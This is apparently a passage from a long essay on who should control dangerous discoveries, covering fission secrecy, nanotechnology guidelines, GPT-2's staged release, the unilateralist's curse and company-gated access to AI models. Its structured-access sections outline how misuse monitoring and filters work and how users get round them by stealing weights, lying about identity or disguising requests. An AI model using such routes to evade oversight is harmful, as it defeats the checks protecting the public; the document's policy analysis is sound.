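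Another German, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron a few months later. By February 1942 the German army knew about it but still rejected graphite, because it saw no practical way to make a purer kind. The Americans succeeded thanks to an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. Germany had stopped importing American coke in January 1940 and was short of coke even for steel.

Park and colleagues have the stronger case, because the army's review shows that the army knew about the boron when it gave up graphite. Fermi's figure would have confirmed Werner Heisenberg's 1939 prediction and might have led Bothe to suspect impurities sooner, but Germany would still have lacked the coke. German secrecy may have done as much damage as American secrecy. The army circulated reports only to those it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learnt directly of Hanle's measurements. With those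 measurements and a better scattering value, he could have calculated 5.0, almost the figure the Americans were using. This fits Kantrowitz's warning that secret projects keep their mistakes for longer.

Szilard's whole campaign probably slowed the German project somewhat, according to a historical study by Katja Grace, summarised in *New report* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. This may not have mattered much, since the Germans were far behind for other reasons. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian tells Grace that the campaign had modest success and a lasting side effect. Between 1939 and 1943 the physicists' self-censorship gradually became military secrecy. The people who set it up had expected it to be temporary. By 1981 Teller, who had voted with Szilard, was writing that America lost far more by restricting information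 than others could gain from seeing it, as Dyson recalls in *Secrecy versus Openness*.

### Rules for a technology nobody has

The Foresight Institute tried to write rules for molecular nanotechnology before anyone could build it. A dozen people, including Drexler, began drafting the guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and the institute published a revised version in June 2000. It urged researchers and companies to adopt their own controls before outsiders imposed poorly informed ones. It left open whether more controls would be necessary, which would depend partly on how well the voluntary ones worked. The institute modeled the guidelines on the rules for genetic engineering that the US National Institutes of Health issued after biologists met at Asilomar in 1975. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their experiments for review under those rules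 although they didn't have to.

Much of the document is about building safety into the machines. Besides the artificial "vitamins" and broadcast instructions that Bruns later took up, it proposes expiry dates and a record of every copy a machine makes. It also recommends that any machine carrying its own blueprint encrypt it so that a single copying error scrambles the whole blueprint, which would stop faulty machines from multiplying and evolving. These are sensible precautions against accidents, but someone who wants a dangerous machine will leave them out.

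Under the guidelines, developers should therefore also give the capability to develop molecular manufacturing only to "responsible actors" who have agreed to the rules, wherever possible, and guard their designs against leaks. Anyone could obtain finished products that complied with the rules. Governments, companies and individuals who refused to follow responsible principles should, if possible, be at a disadvantage in getting access to the technology, its patents and its markets.

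This is hard to reconcile with the openness that the same community was promoting. The open-source proposal by Bruns, which Drexler recommended in 2001, would give designs to everyone, including people who ignore the guidelines. Kantrowitz's main concern, that the public should know what laboratories are doing, is compatible with restraint, because a laboratory can tell the public about its work and still share its designs only with approved partners.

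A later draft, Jacobstein (2006), *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, acknowledges that self-regulation is limited, because nations would struggle to agree on who counts as responsible and a sophisticated and determined adversary could get round most guidelines. It also reports that explicit talk of long-term risks and possible regulation had made the rules harder for people to accept. By then the guidelines had become scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rated their own compliance from 0 to 5. These ratings may help a careful company notice something it has overlooked, but they give outsiders little reason to trust companies that take less care.

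### GPT-2

OpenAI tried voluntary restraint in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with paragraphs of coherent text. Given two sentences about unicorns in the Andes, the model wrote a nine-paragraph news story. OpenAI published a small version with 117 million weights and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion. According to *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019), the company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. In May it released a version with 345 million weights and offered the two larger ones to selected partners working on countermeasures. It released the third version, with 762 million weights, in August and the full model in November.

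Some researchers welcomed the caution, while others accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, or suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argued that withholding the model was either futile or a publicity strategy.

Several other developers followed OpenAI's example. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI held back the largest version of Grover, a similar model, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released a model no bigger than those already public. Connor Leahy, working alone, reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but decided not to, to help establish a norm of responsible release. But in August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, published their own full-size copy, more than two months before OpenAI released the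 original.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and that its software could recognise the model's text about 95 per cent of the time. The first finding does not prove that the caution was unnecessary, because misuse of text is difficult to spot and the delay may itself have prevented some. The episode is better evidence of how researchers behave than of how dangerous the model was. A developer persuaded several competitors to hold back without any law, but their restraint kept the model from the public for less than a year.

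### What the two sides believe

Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, tried to explain why researchers disagreed so sharply about cases like this. A few may value openness for its own sake, but they suggest that most of the disagreement comes from different beliefs about risk, efficacy and future needs. Researchers disagree about whether misuse is a greater danger than the concentration of AI in a few rich laboratories and countries. They also disagree about whether withholding work achieves anything when another group is likely to publish the same work soon, and about whether much more dangerous systems are coming, in which case it makes sense to practise on harmless ones.

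The third argument explains much of the dispute over GPT-2. Someone could think the model was harmless and still approve of the staged release as practice for later systems. That argument has grown stronger as AI systems have become far more capable since 2019. Lipton's complaint was mostly that the staged release was ineffective, and the copy of GPT-2 made at Brown supports it.

Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that AI researchers were less open in practice than their norms implied. Few published everything a colleague would need to reproduce their work easily, usually for practical or commercial reasons. The two wanted the field to agree on who decides about risky work, by what process and with what funding, so that a laboratory could not use the fear of misuse as an excuse to keep its advances to itself. As a simpler check, Crootof suggests that developers describe what a withheld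 system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible.

Partnership on AI tried out such a process in March 2019 at a dinner it held with OpenAI. Guests played the review panel of an imaginary company deciding whether to publish a breakthrough, such as software that finds security holes or generates realistic video. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley describe the results in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* The panels asked how likely and how serious misuse would be, how soon someone else would publish, and what defenders could do during a delay. Many participants thought it easier to prevent harm when planning a project than after finishing it. It might be better not to start a project with obviously bad consequences.

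Among 20 researchers surveyed afterwards, one group thought openness was best in almost all cases, another favoured review before publication, and a third preferred sharing within trusted circles. They agreed that if the field restricted publication at all, it should use common rules rather than let each organisation invent its own. Twenty guests at such events are a poor sample of the profession, but there is also a good mathematical argument for common rules.

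### The unilateralist's curse

The main objection to leaving the decision to researchers is that there are many of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and who can each act alone. Suppose that several laboratories have the same result and that publishing it would do more harm than good. Each laboratory makes its own estimate of the danger and has a probability p of wrongly judging publication safe. The probability that one laboratory correctly holds back is 1 − p. If the n laboratories judge independently, the probability that all of them hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one publishes is therefore:

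1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten laboratories each independently have a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly publishing a dangerous result, the chance that at least one of them publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

| Laboratories | Chance of release if each errs 1% of the time | Chance of release if each errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 50 | 39% | 99% |

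If one laboratory wrongly decides to release 10 per cent of the time, ten laboratories would each have to cut their error rate to about 1 per cent to keep the overall chance of release the same. This calculation probably overstates the problem, because laboratories don't judge independently. They read the same papers and know the same people, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and ten of them may behave more like three or four independent ones. On the other hand, Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good. Joliot also had to think about credit and funding, and such motives make release more likely.

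Giving every reviewer a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten reviewers must all approve a harmless paper, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, they will block it 65 per cent of the time. A field that responds to the unilateralist's curse by letting anyone stop a publication would lose a lot of good research.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks that institutions already deal with most cases. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because the years of trials that follow are designed to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies, where no later stage will catch the mistake. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, and he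 expects future AI to fall into all three categories.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position make themselves less likely to act alone, and suggest several ways to do so. The most obvious is for laboratories to share their evidence, which may bring them to agree. But they may not know who else has the result, and telling each other about it can be the disclosure they are worried about. They may also still disagree after hearing all the evidence.

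A laboratory can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. The winner of an auction is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Similarly, a researcher who thinks publication is safe should ask how likely that is, given that every other laboratory with the result has decided against it. In one version of the model, the benefits of projects and the errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one laboratory has the result, it should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 with two laboratories and to 1 with four. But researchers rarely know how many others have the result or how large their own errors are. The correction also works properly only if the other laboratories make it too, and the most confident one is probably the least likely to do so.

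The last remedy is for researchers to accept a group's decision even when they think it is wrong, as Fermi did in March 1939 when he let the majority overrule him. But a majority can be mistaken, and its decision binds only the people who recognise it. Joliot did not recognise it. Breit's committee solved that problem within the United States because nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. AI has no such checkpoint, since anyone can post a paper or model weights online. GPT-2 became public even though Leahy and several laboratories had agreed to hold back.

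## The case for access controlled by companies

Under structured access, a developer keeps a dangerous machine and sells only its use. Two nanotechnology writers proposed a version of this 17 years before OpenAI tried it with GPT-3.

### The restricted nanofactory

*Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), by Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed controlling manufacturing capacity separately from the products. The nanofactory would be a fairly large, self-contained appliance, with no loose assemblers that could escape. It would build only approved designs. A central controller would have to permit each job and could shut the factory down remotely. Design software would let people invent freely while limiting what their inventions could do.

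Phoenix and Treder also wanted these machines to be widely available. People who already had cheap manufacturing at home would have little reason to pay for a rival project that might produce a factory with no restrictions. This is a strength of the plan, because most controls give the people they exclude a motive to get round them. The Center wanted an international body to run the system, but a company could run it in much the same way.

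Requiring a machine to get permission for each job is a better safeguard than remote shutdown. An owner can defeat remote shutdown by disconnecting the machine, but a machine that needs fresh permission stops working once it is offline. Either safeguard fails if the owner can break the lock, and an owner with the machine at home can spend years trying. If a million owners each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the lock, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Wide distribution removes the motive for rival projects but gives many more people the opportunity to tamper.

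A single failure could also spread quickly. Drexler estimated that production capacity could double every 10,000 seconds. At that rate, one unlocked factory with enough raw material could become more than 250 in a day and more than 100,000 in two.

The plan also needs someone to approve the designs. A reviewer can easily reject a gun, but a small drone is harder to judge because it could deliver medicine or a bomb. Approving standard parts, similar to the limited building blocks Bruns suggested, would take much less work than approving finished products, though people might still combine harmless parts into something harmful. The reviewer would also have great power over the economy, since it could delay a competitor's product and claim safety as the reason.

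### Keeping the model on the server

AI developers can avoid most of the tampering problem because customers can use a model without having a copy of it. Shevlane (2022) named this arrangement in *Structured Access* and made the fullest argument for it. An AI model is information that people can copy, but it is also a tool that they can use remotely. Shevlane compares remote use to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The developer limits what people may do with the model, and also prevents them from altering or reproducing it, since they could otherwise remove those limits.

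Withholding part of the information about a tool is a poor way to control how people use it. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would say offensive things, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not run the chatbot until they found a substitute for the missing code, and then they had all of it. Shevlane concludes that no amount of published information allows only beneficial uses.

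Engineers have tried to build controls into downloadable models, which would make them more like the restricted nanofactory. Some methods encrypt the weights so that the model works well only with a secret key. Others make the model so sensitive to changes that retraining ruins it. Shevlane calls local control an uphill struggle and recommends it mainly where the internet connection is unreliable, as in a self-driving car.

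GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an interface from 2020, was the first prominent test of company-controlled access. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based partly on interviews with AI researchers, describes how the interface worked. Users needed an account and at first had to join a waiting list to get one. Anyone building a product on GPT-3 had to submit it for approval before launch, and OpenAI staff sometimes tested the product themselves. OpenAI classed some uses as safe, such as extracting keywords, and forbade others, such as spam. Staff judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read, so OpenAI used software to look for abuse.

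In April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI asked the game's makers to add a filter. They did, and players complained that the filter also flagged phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI had not foreseen this abuse but could still act against it. It could not have done so if the makers had downloaded the model.

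The monitoring missed a less conspicuous case in the summer of 2020, when Liam Porr, a Berkeley student who had no account, persuaded a doctoral student to run prompts for him. Porr posted the resulting self-help articles online for two weeks, until he chose to stop. He did not say that a machine had written them, and one reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Nothing in the text was suspicious, because the deception lay in where he posted it. A company that sees only requests and answers will always find this kind of misuse hard to detect.

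### What happens to a request

Anthropic currently sells its strongest model under two names. Any customer can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists can use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

A security engineer who wants to ask a model whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in an employer's server first needs an account. According to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*, Anthropic requires a government identity document and a live selfie for some features, and can ban accounts that fail the check. Filters called classifiers then look for dangerous content, and may well stop the engineer's request because a defender testing a flaw asks much the same questions as an attacker. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 in June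 2026, its head of product management for research told Axios that some legitimate security work might be diverted to other models (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

An engineer can apply for looser filters through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which has had three levels of access since October and is closed to people on the free plan. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* that Anthropic reviews applications itself and still blocks prohibited uses for everyone. ArmorCode, a security firm, joined to study how separate flaws combine into an attack. Approval can be quick; a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon. Biologists have a similar scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

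Anthropic normally keeps records of Mythos model use for 30 days to look for abuse. It can suspend a user who breaks the rules or withdraw a whole model. But an attacker who has already received working malicious code keeps it, just as the owner of a nanofactory would keep its products after a shutdown.

| | Restricted nanofactory | AI model behind an interface |
|---|---|---|
| Where the machine is | With the user | On servers the company controls |
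| What it will make | Only approved designs | Anything the filters do not block |
| Who gives permission | A central controller, for each job | Software, for each request; staff vet some users |
| How to cheat | Break the lock on one machine | Steal the weights, lie about who you are or disguise the request |
| How to stop a user | Refuse permission or shut the machine down | Close the account or withdraw the model |
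| Why people might build a rival | Little reason, if everyone has one | Strong reason for anyone the company excludes |

The nanofactory makes only approved products, which is safer than the AI system's rule of allowing anything that isn't forbidden. But requiring approval suits a catalogue of products better than a conversation, because nobody can list every acceptable question in advance. OpenAI came closer to the nanofactory's rule with GPT-3 by approving whole applications, such as a chatbot that answered only questions about mathematics. General-purpose assistants have to rely on filters, which block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones.

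The filters make little difference to most customers and mainly hinder people whose ordinary work looks dangerous. On one test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6 per cent for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 per cent for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to Fable's safeguards.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic divided its customers in this way because of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and declined to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Attackers with the same model could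 have found such flaws before anyone repaired them.

Anthropic therefore gave defenders a head start. The 11 launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security firms Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Cisco; Apple; the bank JPMorganChase; and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (short words or parts of longer ones) they sent and $125 for every million they received. It also gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic reported that within a month the partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

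Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the project, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also joined, and 9to5Mac (2026), citing the Financial Times, named Samsung and NATO among the new members.

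Anthropic sensibly chose partners by how many people depend on their software. When the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who runs Linux can install the repair without having used Mythos. But Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and it had admitted only 200, at most one in a thousand of them. A small company with its own software had to wait, and Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for access behind the scenes. Anthropic also turned away firms controlled from China, according to Constantin (2026) in *I take responsibility*.

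Anthropic's narrow release was the opposite of what Phoenix and Treder recommended. They wanted nearly everyone to have the restricted machine so that few people would want an unrestricted one. Anthropic let in only a few organisations, which gave everyone else a reason to look for an alternative. It never expected its advantage to last, and predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A narrow release makes sense as a way to repair the most important software before then, but it would be a poor permanent arrangement.

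Anthropic has since widened access. It began selling Fable 5 to the public in June, and in August it set up a $35 million fund to provide free use for open-source developers, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). OpenAI had criticised Anthropic for restricting Mythos, but on 30 April it adopted a similar system, limiting its security model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa.

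### The pause on general release

This arrangement depends on good filters. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough for them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his disclosure, which adds that the pause had delayed some launches and would last until the filters improved. Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

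The pause has no fixed end date and is separate from the widely reported six-week delay. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour fits human values and intentions. Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the delay.

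In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can raise standards across the industry. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often became more interested in the practices afterward. OpenAI's change of policy on security models fits this account, though OpenAI may have noticed the same danger once its own models improved. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

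### Safety and profit

A company that sells guarded access also earns more than one that gives its model away, so outsiders can reasonably suspect its motives. Shevlane acknowledges that OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons for keeping GPT-3 behind an interface. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that some researchers had become wary of Anthropic's announcements. The company had described Mythos as too good at finding flaws to release, and then called for a pause in AI development days after confidentially filing to sell shares. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced the November delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut.

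Amodei answers that caution has cost Anthropic money. The company had Mythos-class models in February but sold nothing comparable to the public until June, and he thinks the delay probably sacrificed much of a lead of several months. Constantin reports that Amodei also told critics in October that rivals cite the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards when selling against it. These are real costs, although withholding Mythos also brought the company a great deal of publicity. The rise in the share price proves little about sincerity, because investors can reward a company for caution it would have exercised anyway.

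On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had. A week later it put Fable 5 on sale. Anthropic may have solved the problem by deliberately making the filters too strict, which is much easier than making them precise and fits the warning about legitimate work. But outsiders could do little to check this in a week. A good reason to restrict a model is also a reason to have someone who owns no shares in the company decide when to lift the restriction.

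### Research, theft and dependence

Independent researchers usually see less through an interface than they would with the weights. Developers can partly fix this. OpenAI gradually let GPT-3's users retrain the model remotely and see more of its internal calculations, and it offered academics lower prices. Shevlane suggests that researchers could send the developer a program for examining the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. Approved researchers could get deeper access if they promised not to share anything that would help others rebuild the model. Anthropic has since given some outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. Such access still requires the company's consent, and researchers whose work is likely to embarrass the company may not get it.

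A university department that can't afford the hardware to run a large model can get more use from a cheap account on a company's interface than from free weights. Connor Leahy, who helped EleutherAI build open versions of GPT-3, told Shevlane that people constantly complained they could not run a model a hundredth of GPT-3's size, and that running the full size would take hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

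Theft is a more serious weakness, because a thief who copies the weights escapes every control. An AI company has only a few places to guard, while a nanofactory company would have to rely on the lock on the machine in every home. But the AI company cannot undo even one theft. Customers can also try to copy a model by training another on its answers. OpenAI made this harder by limiting how much each customer could use GPT-3 and by showing only the five most likely next words by default. The interface could not protect the idea behind the model, because OpenAI had published a paper showing how much could be gained by building larger models. Several Chinese groups soon built similar ones. Leahy thought publishing the paper had done nearly all the damage.

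Customers who rely on an interface also have to accept whatever its owner decides. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that day, saying it could not comply any other way. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, quotes the company's announcement, which says the order gave no details of the security concern. Defenders who had built their work around Mythos 5 suddenly lost access to it, while people using open-weight models could continue working. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security and technology industries. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations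 with the government's approval.

Shevlane responds to worries about company power by arguing that free downloads let everyone use a technology but give nobody a say in how others use it. Power over how a technology is used could be shared if a government set rules for who gets access, as it does for shops that sell alcohol, or if an independent organisation hosted many developers' models and decided who may use them. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best place for large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could stop a company from favouring its own customers or changing its terms without warning, but it would still have to obey the government of the country where the servers are.

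## The case for control by governments

Unlike scientists or companies, a government can order everyone in its territory to hold back, including people who see no danger. Joliot was free to ignore Szilard, and the two computer scientists from Brown were free to copy GPT-2, but a law in their own countries would have bound them. Another reason to leave the decision to the state is that whoever releases a dangerous discovery collects the credit or the profit, while strangers bear most of the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from an epidemic or a war. Officials may also have intelligence about foreign weapons programmes that would change a scientist's estimate of the danger. For most inventions these reasons justify only safety rules and the right to sue, but supporters of stronger control think some knowledge is so dangerous that the state must act before anyone uses it, and perhaps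 before anyone discovers it.

### Bill Joy's argument

The best-known version of this argument came from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. As a student he had helped to create a version of the Unix operating system, which spread because he sent it to other researchers, so he was an unlikely critic of sharing. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay in *Wired* magazine, discussed genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, including intelligent machines.

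Joy began with the danger that an engineered organism or an assembler could copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He knew from 25 years of work on computer networks that runaway copying there was mostly a nuisance and at worst disabled a machine or a network, but the same fault in a physical machine could damage the living world.

He expected the new technologies to let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction, because using them would require neither rare materials nor large facilities. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons had usually required large programmes. Companies were also developing the new technologies for profit, so governments could not simply keep the work inside national laboratories, as they had with the atomic bomb.

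Joy did not think defences would solve the problem. He argued that Drexler's "active shields" against dangerous nanomachines might attack the biosphere they were meant to protect, as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He thought shields against the other technologies would be just as dangerous and would come too late.

That left relinquishment, by which Joy meant limiting the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He thought control had to come before the discovery, because nobody has to mine or refine an idea and people can copy it freely. This goes further than secrecy, because a secret can still be stolen. He accepted that open access to information was a basic value of his society, but thought people should reconsider it if it put everyone in danger of extinction.

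Joy acknowledged that enforcement would require inspectors to check companies' laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale, which would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets. Scientists would also adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. The plan would restrict what people may learn but make laboratories much more open to inspection, which is close to the openness Kantrowitz wanted.

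Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons. The United States had concluded that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that others could then easily copy them. This is the best argument in the essay. If a technology is hard to invent and easy to copy, a ban can work before the first example exists, while only a few large organisations can build one. An assembler would fit this description, and so does a large AI model, which is very expensive to train but costs almost nothing to copy. But the argument is hard to reconcile with Joy's claim that knowledge alone will be enough. If a lone individual could build the first dangerous machine, watching the large laboratories would not prevent it.

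Joy's description of the precedent as a "shining example" is too generous. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it. Still, the United States did not obviously suffer for keeping its promise, perhaps because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Joy thought the breakthrough to molecular assemblers was quite likely within 20 years, but it has not happened. His suggestion that intelligent machines might be possible by 2030 has held up much better.

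### A world authority

Joy said little about who would decide what to relinquish. Phoenix and Treder's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology agreed that private decisions were not enough, but in February 2003 it called complete relinquishment as irresponsible as completely unrestricted development. That October it proposed a new international administration for molecular manufacturing, in *CRN Issues Call for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology* (2003). The Center wanted people to have restricted nanofactories at home, which someone would have to control, and it believed that no existing body could manage the risks and the benefits together. Treder warned that creating the new administration might take as long as twenty years and that the technology could arrive sooner. He also wanted to prevent any single nation, bloc or corporation from holding a monopoly.

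In *Ethical Administration of Nanotechnology*, Phoenix (2002) described a "nanotech police" that would look for criminals, terrorists and hobbyists building dangerous devices. It would have to be incorruptible, and it would need broad powers to use force against random people or property because it might have to stop an outbreak of self-copying machines quickly. Phoenix did not want this police force to run everything. He argued that guardians such as the police resist change, companies neglect people who can't pay, and open-source programmers give everything away, including things that are dangerous. Because each group does useful work under rules that would ruin the work of the others, he wanted several organisations with clearly separate responsibilities.

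This is a more realistic division of labour than Joy's, but it relies on a force never abusing its sweeping powers. Phoenix thought such a force would probably also need to deceive people, which would make abuse harder to notice. The Center itself conceded that designing the system would be extremely difficult and that getting governments to adopt it would be even harder (KurzweilAI, *CRN Calls for Global Administration of Molecular Nanotechnology*, 2003), and more than twenty years later neither the authority nor the technology exists.

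### Whether a ban can work

The philosopher Max More answered Joy within weeks, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). More led the institute, which promoted the use of technology to overcome human limits, including ageing. He thought relinquishment was unworkable and unethical. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered wealth, medicine and military power, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to irresponsible ones. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technology faster and work on defences.

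The nuclear example supports More's objection less than he thought. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and about nine have them today. The controls have been useful even though they failed nine times in eighty years. But they worked largely because bombs need uranium or plutonium, which governments can guard and detect. More's objection is much stronger for a technology that needs no such material.

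More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice protects the believer from an infinite loss. He agreed that relinquishment would be right if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the danger of extinction. But he thought it would not greatly reduce the danger, and that it would leave billions of people suffering from diseases the technologies might cure. Even if relinquishment did improve the odds of survival, he thought it might be wrong, because he valued the search for knowledge and human progress above survival alone. Someone who doesn't share those values can still accept his doubts about enforcement.

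According to the Foresight Institute's guidelines, a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks of nanotechnology, but a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave development to the 0.01 per cent who evaded it. The drafters also feared that strict rules would drive research underground and weaken the countries that obeyed them. They saw reasonable arguments on both sides but did not endorse a treaty. In a discussion of the draft in May 2000, Joy suggested requiring developers to carry insurance.

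How much the 0.01 per cent matters depends on how many people are trying and how much they can do alone. As with the unilateralist's curse, the risk grows with the number of groups. If each independently has a 0.01 per cent chance of evading the ban, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent with 100 groups and 63 per cent with 10,000. Those who evade the ban must still finish the work. If a field had 10,000 researchers, 0.01 per cent of them would be one person, who would be unlikely to build a nanofactory alone. The argument is decisive only if a tiny group can finish the work, or can steal a finished machine and copy it. An imperfect prohibition can evidently do some good. The guidelines themselves suggest that moral repugnance may have limited the development and use of biological weapons, even though they are relatively easy to make.

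### Three futures for nanotechnology

The law professor Glenn Reynolds, who had attended the workshop that drafted the guidelines, made the most detailed case against a ban. His *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) compared three futures: prohibition, military secrecy, and modest regulation of civilian research.

A ban would first have to define what it prohibited. A law against assemblers alone would permit nearly all the research leading up to them, and only the final stages would be done in secret. A broader law would cover much of chip manufacturing and biotechnology. Enforcement would be difficult because researchers often built their own scanning microscopes, and a nanotechnology project could pass for ordinary electronics or biology. Officials would also want to approve any research close to the forbidden kind, which would slow honest scientists without stopping those who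 hid their work. Reynolds thought a ban had to be universal and perfect. One that stopped 99.999 per cent of the research might give a few rogue states a monopoly, and nobody else would know how to build countermeasures.

The last point repeats the guidelines' argument with one more nine in the figure, and has the same limits. The problem of definition is more serious, because it would arise even if every country wanted to obey. Reynolds also points out that Drexler at first kept quiet about nanotechnology because he feared its dangers. Drexler then realised that if he could think of it, others could too, and later found that Feynman had anticipated the basic principles decades earlier.

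In the second future, the armed forces would keep nanotechnology secret. Reynolds accepted that this might work for a time and would leave the country less exposed than a ban would. But civilian products go through more testing by more people, so he expected secret military machines to be less reliable and more dangerous. The military would also control the civilian benefits and could, for example, offer a secret treatment for ageing to its political supporters.

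Reynolds preferred the third future, which, like the Foresight guidelines, was based on the 1970s rules for genetic engineering. Regulators would ensure that self-copying machines could not escape from a laboratory or survive outside it, and researchers would otherwise be governed mostly by professional norms. He thought the government could regulate research for safety, but banning research just to prevent people from learning something would probably violate the US Constitution's protection of free speech.

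This is a good plan for preventing accidents, but Reynolds wrote that the real problem with nanotechnology was abuse. To prevent abuse he proposed licences, export controls and built-in safeguards, though he admitted that determined offenders could get round licences and that safeguards would not stop every abuser. He shows that a ban on the whole field would be a mistake, but not that his own plan could cope with someone who wants to cause harm.

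### Atomic secrets

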